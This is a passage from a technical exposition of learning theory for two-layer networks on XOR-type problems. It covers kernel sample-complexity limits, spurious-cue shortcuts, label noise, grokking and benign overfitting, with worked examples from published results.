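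Only a fraction of the neurons had to align with the right direction on their own, and the second layer then amplified those neurons. This helps explain why extra width does no harm here. The theorem holds for any width from a power of log d up to a power of d.

### Why fixed features need d² examples

A kernel method's features are fixed, so training cannot enlarge the part of them that carries the signal. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that this limits accuracy on a rotated version of the problem. In their data the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label +1 and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. With up to d² training examples, every predictor built from the network's tangent kernel and those examples almost certainly has a test error above some positive constant that does not depend on d. This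 holds even for an infinitely wide network.

A counting argument gives the intuition for the original problem. With n training examples, a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, which are fixed before the method uses any labels. The label could be the product of any of about d²/2 pairs of coordinates, and these products are uncorrelated with one another. On average, n functions can therefore capture at most a fraction n/(d²/2) of each product. For d = 10,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.02%. The kernel depends only on lengths and angles, so it cannot give the right pair more weight than the others. This argument concerns squared error, whereas the proof by Wei and colleagues covers classification errors directly.

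They also proved that a network with at least four hidden neurons needs only on the order of d examples if its weights exactly minimise the loss plus a very small penalty on large weights. Ordinary training may not find those weights, and their proof that training can reach them requires an infinitely wide network and a noisy form of gradient descent. Glasgow showed that about d examples are also enough for standard training of an ordinary finite network.

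Training can take even fewer steps. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) replaced the ReLU with a square, trained only the first layer, and used a step size as large as the width. The signal then roughly doubles at each step. A square suits this task because (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂ contains the product the network must compute.

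| Method | Width needed | Steps | Examples, up to log factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-feature training | power of d | d² | d² |
| ReLU network (Glasgow) | power of log d | power of log d | d |
| Squared activation (Taheri and colleagues) | constant | log d | d |

The logarithmic factors can be enormous. The theorem of Taheri and colleagues requires batches of d·(log d)¹⁴ examples. At d = 10,000 this factor is about 3 × 10¹³, which makes the guarantee far worse than d². The proofs therefore establish how the requirement grows for very large d, and experiments are needed to show what happens at ordinary sizes. In simulations by Taheri and colleagues, a network of width 20 reached a test error below 1% with batches of 3d examples and a number of steps that grew with log d.

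Glasgow showed that any algorithm that treats all rotations of the input alike, as standard training does, has an error of at least 3% with fewer than d/(log d)² examples, so no such algorithm can succeed with much fewer than d. The limit comes from the kind of algorithm, since far fewer examples contain enough information to find the right coordinates. For d = 10,000, a program designed for labels that are minus the product of two coordinates could test all 50 million pairs, and 40 random examples would almost always rule out every wrong pair.

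### No training set to memorise

Glasgow's network trains on a new batch at every step, and for large d examples almost never repeat, so it has no fixed training set to memorise. The labels are also always correct. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find useful features among thousands of irrelevant directions, but not whether the network would also memorise wrong labels if it trained repeatedly on a fixed set that contained them.

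Reusing a fixed data set makes the mathematics harder too. After the first pass, the weights depend on the examples that supply the next gradient, so sampling errors may not average out. A standard remedy is to prove that the gradient on the training set is close to the true average for all possible weights at once. For this problem, that takes on the order of d² examples, which would cancel the advantage over kernels. Glasgow's proof also does not cover training on one example at a time, because it relies on large batches to control the error at each step.

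Without data reuse, wrong labels would at first only slow the network down. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped at random, the average of y·x and the growth rate of the signal part are both multiplied by 1 − 2r. With r = 0.1, the 1,150 steps in the illustration become about 1,450. Taheri and colleagues listed XOR with corrupted labels as a direction for future work. For well-separated XOR clusters, Frei and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had already shown what can happen when flipped labels are combined with data reuse.

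### Inputs close to the boundary

With inputs of ±1, every example is well away from the boundary between the classes. Real examples are often closer to it. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the analysis to inputs whose coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The label is still positive when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, but either coordinate can now be arbitrarily close to zero, so a tiny change in it can flip the label.

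The early mechanism still works, but the signal part now grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, because inputs near the boundary pull almost equally along μ₁ and μ₂ and contribute little to the difference. In the illustration with d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the signal part would take about 1,800 steps to catch up instead of 1,150.

The later phase needed a new argument because, as Glasgow had pointed out, the signal part might grow in the wrong direction with Gaussian inputs if the four clusters became too unequal. Braun and Imaizumi sort the neurons into four blocks by the sign of a and the direction each neuron first leans. Individual neurons in a block grow at quite different rates, but a rotation turns each block's expected behaviour into that of any other, so the averages over large blocks stay nearly equal. The proof then tracks those averages instead of controlling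 every neuron.

Training still needs d examples up to logarithmic factors, but the bound on the loss is weak, of order 1/√(log log d). Without its unknown constant, the bound is about 0.67 at d = 10,000 and still about 0.43 at d = 10¹⁰⁰, compared with a loss of about 1.39 for an untrained network. Inputs near the boundary cause this slow improvement. A second, more informative result is that for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, the trained network almost certainly classifies a new input correctly if both x₁ and x₂ are further than ε from zero. In a simulation with d = 600, 400 neurons and batches of 82,000, the network made mistakes only on points very close to the boundary.

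In additional experiments, training also worked with other symmetric input distributions. When the irrelevant and relevant directions had unequal variances, the network still learned the boundary, but the weights moved in a less orderly way. With wavy boundaries, it learned only a linear approximation and then stopped improving. Flipping 5% of the labels noticeably reduced test performance, although the boundary shifted only slightly. The estimate above predicts only 10% slower growth early in training, so it evidently leaves out something about later training. Memorisation is unlikely to have caused the drop, since training draws a new batch at every step.

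### Adding a misleading cue

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) gives the network an easier alternative to XOR, which the earlier setups lacked. The label is still −x₁x₂, but the third coordinate x₃ equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and is the opposite of the label in the remaining share λ (the minority group). A small λ therefore means a strong correlation between x₃ and the label, and at λ = 1/2 the problem is the original one. The other d − 3 coordinates are random.

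The first-phase analysis shows why the network learns this cue before XOR. A neuron fires on about half of all inputs, and y·x₃ averages 1 − 2λ, so each step adds about ηa(1/2 − λ) to the neuron's weight on x₃, regardless of that weight's current value. The XOR part of the neuron's weights instead grows in proportion to its own size, which starts at only 1/√d of the full weight vector.

In the illustration, with λ = 0.1, the first step adds 0.004|a| to the weight on x₃ and only about 0.00004|a| to the signal part. In some neurons the weight on x₃ starts with the wrong sign for their a, but it typically flips within three steps. From then on the two layers reinforce each other, and the weight on x₃ grows to the initial length of the weight vector in about 220 steps, while the signal part would have needed about 1,150 even without competition.

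A head start alone would only delay the learning of XOR, but a strong cue also suppresses the growth of the signal in two ways. The first is through the loss: when the network relies on x₃, it classifies the majority group correctly and with growing confidence, so those examples contribute less and less to the gradient. When λ is small, they make up nearly all the data.

The second way is through the firing of the neurons. The signal part grows only from inputs close to a neuron's threshold, where the small contribution w·z can determine whether the neuron fires. Once the weight on x₃ is large, such inputs become exponentially rare. The value of x₃ then almost always determines whether the neuron fires, so its firing carries almost no information about z.

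LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this happens when λ is much smaller than 1/log d. They trained the network for about as many steps as XOR would need without the cue, or slightly fewer, depending on the initialisation scale. With high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, for a constant c. As d grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 100% and minority accuracy to zero. With very small starting weights, the result holds even though the network sees far more examples than XOR alone would require.

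The condition on λ ensures that the weight on the cue, x₃, keeps growing throughout the period the proof covers. A network that uses only x₃ minimises its loss when its confidence equals the cue's reliability, for instance 99% when λ = 0.01. Above that confidence, the minority examples are rare but so badly misclassified that they contribute more to the gradient than the majority, and the weight on x₃ begins to shrink. By the end of the period, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label on a majority example has fallen to around 1/log d, so the weight is still growing only if λ is smaller than this probability.

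The proof is also limited to two-layer networks, inputs of ±1, fresh batches, and one true feature competing with one cue. It applies at a particular stopping time and does not establish what would happen if training continued.

### Weaker correlations and longer training

When λ does not shrink as d grows, the XOR signal can recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with d = 100, ten neurons and batches of 5,000. With λ = 0.1, the cue kept growing and the signal stayed small. For large enough λ, the weight on x₃ rose and then fell, and several neurons turned towards the XOR directions around step 500. The network ended up with separate neurons for XOR and for the cue, and classified both the majority and minority groups correctly.

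They have no full proof for this case, only a calculation for one idealised neuron. In this model, the cue first settles at the strength that matches its reliability. The signal then grows exponentially at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

per unit of training time, where one unit is 1/η steps. It overtakes the cue after a finite time for every λ between 0 and 1/2, but that time becomes very long when λ is small.

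The factor λ(1 − λ) also appears in the earlier paper *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024). It arises because, with logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. If the network has learned only the cue, with the appropriate confidence, this probability is λ for the majority, which makes up 1 − λ of the data, and 1 − λ for the minority, which makes up λ. The average is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 when the network has learned nothing, so learning the cue multiplies the gradient towards the true feature by 4λ(1 − λ).

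The following table applies both formulas. The last column uses η = 0.01 and an initial signal part of length 0.0001 as an example.

| Minority share λ | Gradient towards the true feature, relative to no cue | Steps until the signal overtakes the cue (idealised neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | about 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | about 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0040 | about 74,000 |

These times are rough at best, because the idealised model describes a single neuron and omits some of the suppression in the full network.

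Qiu and colleagues observed much of this in experiments two years before the proof. They used *parity* functions, which multiply several signs together and become much harder to learn as the number of signs increases. XOR is the two-sign case with a minus sign in front. In one set-up, the label was the product of ten coordinates and the cue was the product of four others. They trained a two-layer network of width 100 on fresh data and measured how long it took to learn the true function.

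Simpler cues delayed learning more, though even a cue almost as complex as the true function caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, above which learning time rose steeply. Even when the cue agreed with the label in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the true function perfectly. This is consistent with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which covers training only up to the point where XOR alone would have been learned. Together, the two results suggest that a strong cue can delay learning of the right feature for a very long time but does not necessarily prevent it.

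In these experiments, too, separate groups of neurons came to represent the cue and the true function. When the correlation was weak, with the cue matching the label in about 60% of cases, the network gradually lost the cue after learning the true function. It kept a strongly correlated cue, even with a penalty on large weights. One reason is that when predictions based on the true function have limited confidence, using the cue as well can still lower the loss slightly.

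### When the right feature is there but unused

A network may represent the true feature in its hidden layer before its predictions rely much on it. Qiu and colleagues tested this by retraining only the output weights on data where the cue was unrelated to the label. Accuracy on the true function improved consistently, with the largest gains early in training. Retraining worked mainly by reducing the weight on the cue neurons relative to the others, which is possible because the two groups are separate.

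Other corrections rely on the order in which a network learns features. One approach trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the likely minority group, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. This fits the simple XOR case, where a network that has just learned the cue misclassifies exactly the minority. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, the brief training has to last at least until the end of their first phase, since earlier mistakes may have little to do with the cue.

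The approach can fail when the network does not learn the features one after the other. Qiu and colleagues also studied *staircase* functions, which combine one coordinate with products of two, three and more, so that a network can learn them piece by piece. The network learned parts of the cue and parts of the true function at the same time. The overlap between the suspected and actual minority groups (the number of examples in both divided by the number in either) never reached 0.5, and giving the suspected examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the minority group.

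An ordinary test set would not reveal this problem, as with any misleading cue. A network that relies entirely on x₃ has learned the wrong feature without memorising anything. Its hidden weights have moved far from their random initial values towards a direction that predicts the label.

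## XOR clusters with flipped labels

A related problem, XOR clusters, adds a fixed training set and wrong labels, both absent from Glasgow's setting. The signal directions are still known.

Each input is x = ν + ξ, where the centre ν is μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ or −μ₂ with equal probability, and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each of the d coordinates. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are at right angles and have the same length ‖μ‖. The correct label is +1 when ν is ±μ₁ and −1 when ν is ±μ₂. Each of the n training labels is flipped with probability r, and gradient descent uses the same n examples at every step.

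The length ‖μ‖ sets the strength of the signal. The noise vector has a length of about √d, which can be far greater than ‖μ‖, but its component along any single direction is only about 1. With d = 40,000 and ‖μ‖ = 35, the noise vector is nearly six times as long as a cluster centre, yet the four clusters are far apart when projected onto the plane of μ₁ and μ₂, which the network has to find.

### Where fixed features fail

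In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021), Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues compared small two-layer networks with random-feature models, which fix their hidden weights at random values and train only the output weights. They used correct labels and a new example at every step, so their results are about finding features and do not test memorisation.

Even with the centres known, assigning each input to the nearest one misclassifies points that land closer to a neighbouring centre. By the formula of Refinetti and colleagues, this happens to about 14.5% of new inputs at ‖μ‖ = 2 and 3.3% at ‖μ‖ = 3. A trained network with four ReLU neurons came close to this limit over the whole range of signal strengths, using a number of examples proportional to d. Random features, even an unlimited number of them, did no better than guessing unless ‖μ‖² was well above d/√n. For a fixed ‖μ‖,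 they therefore need on the order of d² examples. With d = n = 10,000, they need ‖μ‖ to be well above 10.

The cluster centres have little effect on random features. Along a random hidden weight vector of length 1, the noise contributes about 1 and the centre only about ‖μ‖/√d. Over such a small range, the ReLU's response, averaged over the noise, is almost linear in the centre's contribution. Centres at μ₁ and −μ₁ therefore shift the response by nearly equal and opposite amounts, so its average over the two positive clouds is nearly the same as over the two negative ones. After passing through the random features, the clouds still form an XOR pattern, which the linear output layer can't separate.

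The slight curvature in each feature's response has an effect of about ‖μ‖²/d. The squared effects of P features add up to about P‖μ‖⁴/d², which reaches 1 when ‖μ‖² is about d/√P, a rough estimate of the threshold. With fewer examples than features, n replaces P.

### Covering all four clouds

Four neurons are enough only if each ends up pointing at a different centre. Refinetti and colleagues ran 20 simulations at each of several widths and found that wider networks reached the best solution more often. Among the runs that reached it, wider networks were no more accurate.

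Sarao Mannelli, Ivashinka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, attribute the failures to random initialisation. Several neurons may start out pointing towards the same centre and leave another uncovered, and when the noise is very small, the network can't recover. If each neuron settles on one of the four centres at random, the probability that all four are covered is only 9% with four neurons, 78% with ten and 99% with twenty. In the paper's calculations, extra neurons lowered the average loss unless the clouds overlapped too much for any width to help. At intermediate noise levels, a four-neuron network also covered more centres when it trained on easier examples first, but this advantage disappeared in wide enough networks.

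A network whose neurons miss one of the four centres is less accurate on new inputs. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Grok for You* that, on a version of this problem, no network with three ReLU neurons can classify more than 75% of new inputs correctly. The three-neuron network they trained reached about 75%, and its neurons pointed at three of the four centres.

Extra width can therefore help a network find useful features, even though four neurons could represent the XOR function. But these studies all used correct labels, and extra neurons might also make it easier to fit wrong labels.

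### A strong signal: the network ignores wrong labels

The theorem of Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, first released in 2022, requires a very strong signal, with ‖μ‖² at least a large multiple of d, so each centre is longer than the entire noise vector. The share of wrong labels must be below a small constant, but an adversary may choose which labels to corrupt. Gradient descent trains the first layer, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m.

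After a small number of steps, which does not grow with n or d, the network predicts the true label of every training example, including those whose labels were flipped. Its error on new examples with equally noisy labels is at most r plus a term of order 1/√n. Unlike in Glasgow's result, the number of examples needed does not grow with d, because the signal is much stronger.

As in Glasgow's analysis, a typical neuron's weights start out slightly aligned with one of the cluster centres. Because the signal is stronger here, this alignment makes the neuron activate on noticeably more than half of that cluster and noticeably less than half of the opposite one. A single large gradient step then strengthens the alignment enough that the neuron activates on all of its cluster and none of the opposite one. Frei and colleagues call this "random feature amplification".

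A neuron can fire on the right cloud and still not be useful. If it points along μ₁ + 100μ₂ and has a positive output weight, it fires on the cloud around μ₁ but responds far more strongly to the cloud around μ₂, which has the opposite label. The proof therefore also shows that each useful neuron stays nearly at right angles to the other pair of centres while its component along its own centre grows.

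The network predicts the correct labels for the examples with flipped labels because these examples differ little from the correctly labelled ones in the same cluster. The difference between two examples from the same cluster is much smaller than the length of the cluster's centre vector, so a neuron that responds to the centre responds almost equally to both. Most labels are correct, so they determine the direction of training. To fit a flipped label, the weights would have to grow along the small details specific to that example, and training stops before this happens.

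Frei and colleagues illustrate the result with 5,000 examples in two dimensions, 15% of them with flipped labels, and a network of width 500. After 3,000 steps, the network classified every clean example correctly and predicted the opposite of every flipped label. This run is much longer than their proof covers, since the theorem's formula gives only 6 steps at that step size. The case is also unusually favourable because two dimensions leave no irrelevant directions, so the network could fit a flipped label only by changing its predictions in a small region around that example.

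Stopping early matters more when d is small relative to n. In another experiment, with 400 neurons and 15% of the labels flipped, Frei and colleagues kept training until the network had fitted the wrong labels too. Test accuracy fell when n was much larger than d, but when d was much larger than n it stayed at 85%, the best possible when 15% of the test labels are also wrong. Their proof does not cover this second case, where fitting the noise did no harm.

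### A weak signal: the network fits everything first

Xu and colleagues proved such a result for a much weaker signal in a much higher dimension. They also train only the first layer, starting from weights so small that the first gradient step practically replaces them.

| | Frei and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of a centre, ‖μ‖² | at least a large multiple of d | at least C·n^0.51·√d and at most d/(C·n²) |
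| Number of steps | a constant | up to √n |
| Flipped training labels | all contradicted | all fitted, from the first step on |
| Test error | at most r plus a term of order 1/√n, on noisy labels | close to 1/2 after one step, later close to zero, on correct labels |

C is a large constant whose value the proof does not specify. Xu and colleagues attribute the different behaviour to the signal strength, which also affects how much each network needs to learn features. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, ‖μ‖² is above d/√n, the level that fixed features require, so a random-feature model could probably solve the problem too. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, ‖μ‖² is far below that level, and random features would do no better than guessing if the scaling of Refinetti and colleagues still holds when n is much smaller than d.

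The right-hand column describes grokking. The theorem guarantees a test error of at most exp(−c·n^0.99·‖μ‖⁴/d), for some constant c, from about step C·n^0.01, which grows slowly with n, up to step √n. Under the theorem's conditions, this bound is almost zero for large n.

### How one step memorises every label

As in Glasgow's first phase, the loss starts with the same slope on every example, here 1/2. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if neuron j fires on example i at the start and 0 otherwise. After one step the neuron's weights are

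wⱼ ≈ (η·aⱼ/2n) · Σᵢ sᵢⱼ yᵢ xᵢ.

Each neuron's weight vector has therefore become a sum of the training inputs on which the neuron fired, each added or subtracted depending on its label and the sign of aⱼ.

Now take any input x and write qⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢⱼ yᵢ (xᵢ·x). Apart from the factor η/2n, neuron j contributes aⱼ·max(0, aⱼqⱼ) to the output. If aⱼ = 1/√m, this equals max(0, qⱼ)/m. If aⱼ = −1/√m, it equals −max(0, −qⱼ)/m. Half the neurons are of each sort, and max(0, q) − max(0, −q) = q, so the ReLU cut-off cancels and the average contribution is qⱼ/(2m). Each neuron fires on an example with a probability of one half, which supplies another factor of 1/2. Adding up all m neurons gives

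f(x) ≈ (η/8n) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

After one step, the network is practically a linear classifier that predicts the sign of v·x, where v = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

This rule fits training example k if yₖ(v·xₖ) is positive. The example's own term contributes yₖ²‖xₖ‖² = ‖xₖ‖², which is about d + ‖μ‖² and is positive whether or not the label is correct. The other n − 1 terms are small because random vectors in a very high dimension are almost at right angles. Under the theorem's conditions, the cosine of the angle between any two training inputs is at most 2/(C·n²), so even if all the other terms were negative, they could not outweigh the example's own.

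On a new input there is no such term, so only the clouds contribute. For an input near μ₁, the training examples around μ₁ add about ‖μ‖² each and those around −μ₁ subtract as much, since both have the label +1. The two groups cancel except for a chance surplus on one side, typically of order √n examples. If the surplus is around μ₁, the rule correctly labels new inputs near μ₁ as +1 but wrongly labels those near −μ₁ as −1. The same happens with μ₂ and −μ₂, so the rule gets one cloud of each pair right and its accuracy is 50%.

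Xu and colleagues ran simulations with d = 40,000, n = 200 and ‖μ‖ = 2.5√(d/n) ≈ 35, and flipped 5% of the labels. With these values, the typical contributions to v·x are as follows, with the sign chosen so that a positive total fits the label.

| Contribution | Training example | New example |
|---|---|---|
| The example's own term | +41,250 | none |
| Chance surplus in one of two opposite clouds | ±12,500 | ±12,500 |
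| Overlap of the noise vectors | ±2,900 | ±2,900 |

A training example's own term is more than two and a half times as large as the other terms combined, so the rule almost always fits that example. For a new example, the chance surplus usually determines the prediction.

The first step therefore moves every neuron far from its starting weights and towards the training data without producing a useful feature. The weights have a component in the signal plane, but after this step the neurons with positive output weights point along μ₂ as much as along μ₁.

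### How the neurons turn towards the centres

That first step also changes which examples each neuron fires on. If a neuron with a positive output weight fired on an example labelled +1, the step added that input to the neuron's weights, so the neuron now fires strongly on it. If the example was labelled −1, the step subtracted the input, so the neuron no longer fires on it.

For examples on which the neuron did not fire initially, the weights contain no such term, so the signal direction determines whether it fires. By chance, the neuron had fired on a few more correctly labelled examples around one of the centres μ₁ and −μ₁ than around the other. Suppose it had fired on more around μ₁. The neuron now fires on the examples around μ₁ that it had missed, but still does not fire on those it had missed around −μ₁. It therefore fires on nearly all of the n/4 or so examples around μ₁, but on only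 about half of those around −μ₁.

The imbalance in favour of μ₁ has grown from around √n examples to around n/8. Each later step pulls the weights towards μ₁ by an amount proportional to (n/8)‖μ‖², and these pulls add up because they are all in the same direction.

The same neuron's weights barely grow along μ₂. Most examples around ±μ₂ have the label −1, so whenever one of them makes the neuron fire, the next step subtracts that input from the weights and stops the neuron from firing on it. Only the flipped examples, labelled +1, keep pulling the weights toward them. About as many of these lie around μ₂ as around −μ₂, so their pulls nearly cancel.

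Xu and colleagues proved that after t steps the component along the useful centre is of order t, while the component along the wrong pair of centres is at most of order 1 + t·√(log n/n), in the same units. The two are similar in size after the first step, and then the useful one becomes larger. Neurons with negative output weights turn towards μ₂ and −μ₂ in the same way. The whole network comes to follow the XOR rule |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x| on new inputs.

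The network still fits the flipped labels because each training example also keeps adding to its own term. On a flipped example, that term grows in proportion to d at every step, while the opposing contribution from the correct cloud grows at most in proportion to n‖μ‖². The theorem requires d to be at least C·n²‖μ‖², so the memorised term stays larger by a factor of n or more.

On a new example, the correct cloud contributes a term of order n‖μ‖², and the only interference is the random overlap between noise vectors, which is of order √(nd). The squared ratio of these terms is n‖μ‖⁴/d, which is the quantity in the theorem's error bound apart from a tiny power of n. Gradient descent therefore finds a solution much like the six-neuron network built by hand earlier, with the rule in the signal subspace and the exceptions in the orthogonal noise subspace.

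Grokking here needs no weight decay, which was considered crucial in earlier accounts. The network memorises first because a linear rule can fit the training set in such a high dimension, and gradient descent finds one in a single step. The network takes longer to learn the useful directions because its neurons must first respond more selectively to the examples.

### How far the theorem reaches

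The conditions are severe. Combining d ≥ C·n²‖μ‖² with ‖μ‖² ≥ C·n^0.51·√d gives √d ≥ C²·n^2.51, and therefore

d ≥ C⁴·n^5.02.

For n = 100 examples, the dimension d must be above 10¹⁰ even before we multiply by C⁴, so a single hidden neuron would have more than ten billion weights. Braun and Imaizumi also point out that the clusters must be further apart as the dimension grows.

The guarantee ends after √n steps, which is 10 steps for n = 100. Its useful part begins at step C·n^0.01, so if C were 100, there would be no useful part for n below about 12,000. The proof needs the √n limit to keep all the examples about equally influential. As training continues, examples that the network fits confidently contribute less to the gradient, and those with flipped labels could dominate it. Xu and colleagues left open what happens after √n steps.

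Their simulations suggest that the behaviour also occurs well outside the conditions the proof requires. With d = 40,000 and n = 200, the dimension is more than a thousand times too small for the theorem even if C is 1, since n²‖μ‖² is 50 million. The signal is also too weak, with ‖μ‖² = 1,250 where the theorem would need about 3,000. Over 100 runs with networks of width 1,000, median training accuracy still reached 100% after one step, while test accuracy was close to 50%. Median test accuracy later rose to 100%, and the network kept fitting the flipped labels. The neurons with positive output weights were spread equally along μ₁ and μ₂ after the first step and had shifted clearly towards ±μ₁ by the tenth.

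With a step size 10,000 times smaller, the network took longer to fit the training set and to do well on new examples, but the two still happened in the same order. Also training the output weights made little difference.

One simulation, with 2,000 training examples instead of 200, did worse. Its median test accuracy stayed near 90%, even after ten times as many steps. More data usually helps, but here it makes the examples less nearly orthogonal, so fitting the flipped ones disturbs predictions for new inputs more. The signal may also have been weaker, because the simulations set ‖μ‖ to 2.5√(d/n), which shrinks as n grows, unless Xu and colleagues kept ‖μ‖ at its old value. Either way, the result agrees with the experiment by Frei and colleagues in which fitting the noise was harmless only when d was much larger than n.

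Grokking on this problem does not require wrong labels or extremely small starting weights. Xu, Ni and colleagues used 400 correctly labelled examples in 80,000 dimensions, with signal coordinates of ±1 and all other coordinates ±0.05. They trained both layers of a network of width 2,048 from the standard starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library. The network fitted the training set by the fifth epoch but began to do well on new examples only around the eightieth.

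Xu, Ni and colleagues then tested whether the missing features cause the delay. They used the hidden weights of the trained three-neuron network, which cannot exceed 75% accuracy, as the first stage of a larger network. These three directions already pick out the signal plane, so the first stage removes most of the noise from the input. They proved that the larger network then learns the task without a delay. This is stronger evidence than watching the weights turn, because changing the features removed the delay.

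In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) looked for other ways to speed up grokking by adding seven mechanisms modelled on the brain to a network. Leon tested them on 40,000-dimensional clusters with 5% of the labels flipped, and on a task whose label is the product of three signs. The strongest and most consistent benefit came from raising the firing threshold of neurons that fire too often and lowering it for those that rarely fire. This fits the explanation that neurons have to become selective, although Leon did not set out to test it.

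*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) proves results for a related problem without either of the theorem's main limits. In this problem, the signal and the noise are in separate parts of the input instead of being added together. The dimension then only has to be of order n² and n‖μ‖², up to logarithmic factors, and training can continue until the loss on the noisy training set is as small as desired.

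Meng and colleagues also proved where benign overfitting stops. If n‖μ‖⁴ is above a certain multiple of d, the test error is close to r, the best possible with noisy labels. If it is below a smaller multiple, the error exceeds r by at least a fixed amount for any training time the theorem covers. The same ratio, n‖μ‖⁴/d, appears in the error bound of Xu and colleagues. However, Meng and colleagues' network doesn't have to separate signal from noise within one vector, which may partly explain why their result needs much weaker conditions.

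## Artificial images with a signal patch and a noise patch

We can calculate how much signal and how much noise a neuron has learned when the two occupy separate parts of the input, as in the data of Meng and colleagues. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this for a simpler problem, without XOR, in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Each input has two patches of d numbers, a bit like a picture with an object in one half and an unrelated background in the other. The signal patch is yμ, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and its position is random. The other patch is a noise vector ξ, different for every example, with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to μ. Its length is about σ√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares lengths here, is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). All labels are correct.

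In this convolutional network, each hidden neuron, or *filter*, applies the same weight vector w to both patches and adds the two responses, so it doesn't matter which patch holds the signal. The network has m filters with output weight +1/m and m with −1/m, and training changes only the hidden weights. Instead of the ReLU, Cao and colleagues use max(0, z)^q with q > 2, which makes strong responses grow faster than weak ones.

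A network that responds to μ classifies every input correctly. But if d is larger than n, a network can also fit the training set using the noise vectors alone, and it would then do no better than chance on new inputs.

### One coefficient for the signal and one for each example

Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training patches to a filter. At any time, its weights are therefore

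w = w₀ + jγ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is the random start and j is the sign of the filter's output weight. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised example i. Glasgow's split had a single part for all the noise, whereas this one shows memorisation example by example.

All the coefficients start at zero. Write φ for the activation function, φ′ for its slope, and gᵢ for the steepness of the loss on example i, which is about 1/2 at first and shrinks as the network fits the example. In one step,

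γ grows by (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·Σᵢ gᵢφ′(w·yᵢμ),

ρᵢ grows by (η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖²·gᵢφ′(w·ξᵢ) if yᵢ = j.

If yᵢ and j differ, ρᵢ falls instead, but only slightly, because the filter soon stops firing on that patch.

The first formula sums over the whole training set, and a given filter fires on the signal patch of about half the examples. The second formula contains only example i. More data therefore speeds up signal learning relative to memorisation, while a long noise vector does the opposite.

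### Which coefficient grows first

Suppose each starting weight has standard deviation σ₀. A filter's response to the signal starts at around σ₀‖μ‖, and its response to a noise patch at around σ₀σ√d. Since φ′(z) is proportional to z^(q−1), growth accelerates, and most of the time passes while the response is still close to its starting size. Leaving out constant factors, the number of steps until a response reaches 1 is

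- m/(η·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q) for the signal,
- n·m/(η·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q) for a noise patch.

The second number divided by the first is n·SNR^q. If this ratio is well above 1, the signal grows first. The network then fits all the examples, every gᵢ shrinks, and the noise coefficients stay small. If the ratio is well below 1, the network fits each example through its noise patch, and the gᵢ shrink before it learns much of the signal.

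For example, take q = 3, n = 1,000 and noise vectors of length 1, and measure time in units of m/(ησ₀) steps. With ‖μ‖ = 0.2, learning the signal takes about 125 units and memorising the noise takes 1,000, so n·SNR³ = 8 and the network learns the signal. With ‖μ‖ = 0.05, learning the signal takes 8,000 units and memorising the noise still takes 1,000, so the network memorises the noise. With 64,000 examples, memorising the noise would take 64,000 units, and the network would learn even the weaker signal first.

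Cao and colleagues proved that the training loss falls below any chosen ε in two cases, but the test loss differs between them. If n·SNR^q is at least of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²). If 1/(n·SNR^q) is at least of order 1, again up to logarithmic factors, the test loss stays above a constant.

In the first case, which they call benign overfitting, the network hardly overfits. Its noise coefficients never grow beyond the size of the random initial responses, and with correct labels it can fit the training set without memorising. We need some wrong labels to find out whether a network can memorise and still predict well in this model.

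### Standard ReLU and flipped labels

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped each label with probability r and used the ordinary ReLU. They also let the noise vectors have a component along μ. On a flipped example, the signal patch contradicts the label, so the network can fit it only through the noise patch.

With a ReLU, φ′ is 1 whenever a filter is active, so a strong response no longer grows faster than a weak one. The signal and noise coefficients then grow together. Kou and colleagues proved that the ratio of γ to the sum of all the ρᵢ stays on the order of SNR² throughout training.

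We can get the threshold from this ratio. To fit the training set, the noise coefficients have to reach a size of about 1 each, so their sum is about n and γ is about n·SNR². That is roughly what the signal patch of a new input contributes to the output. As with the XOR clusters, the interference comes from chance overlaps with the memorised noise, here about 1/√d for each example and √(n/d) in total. The squared ratio of the two contributions is

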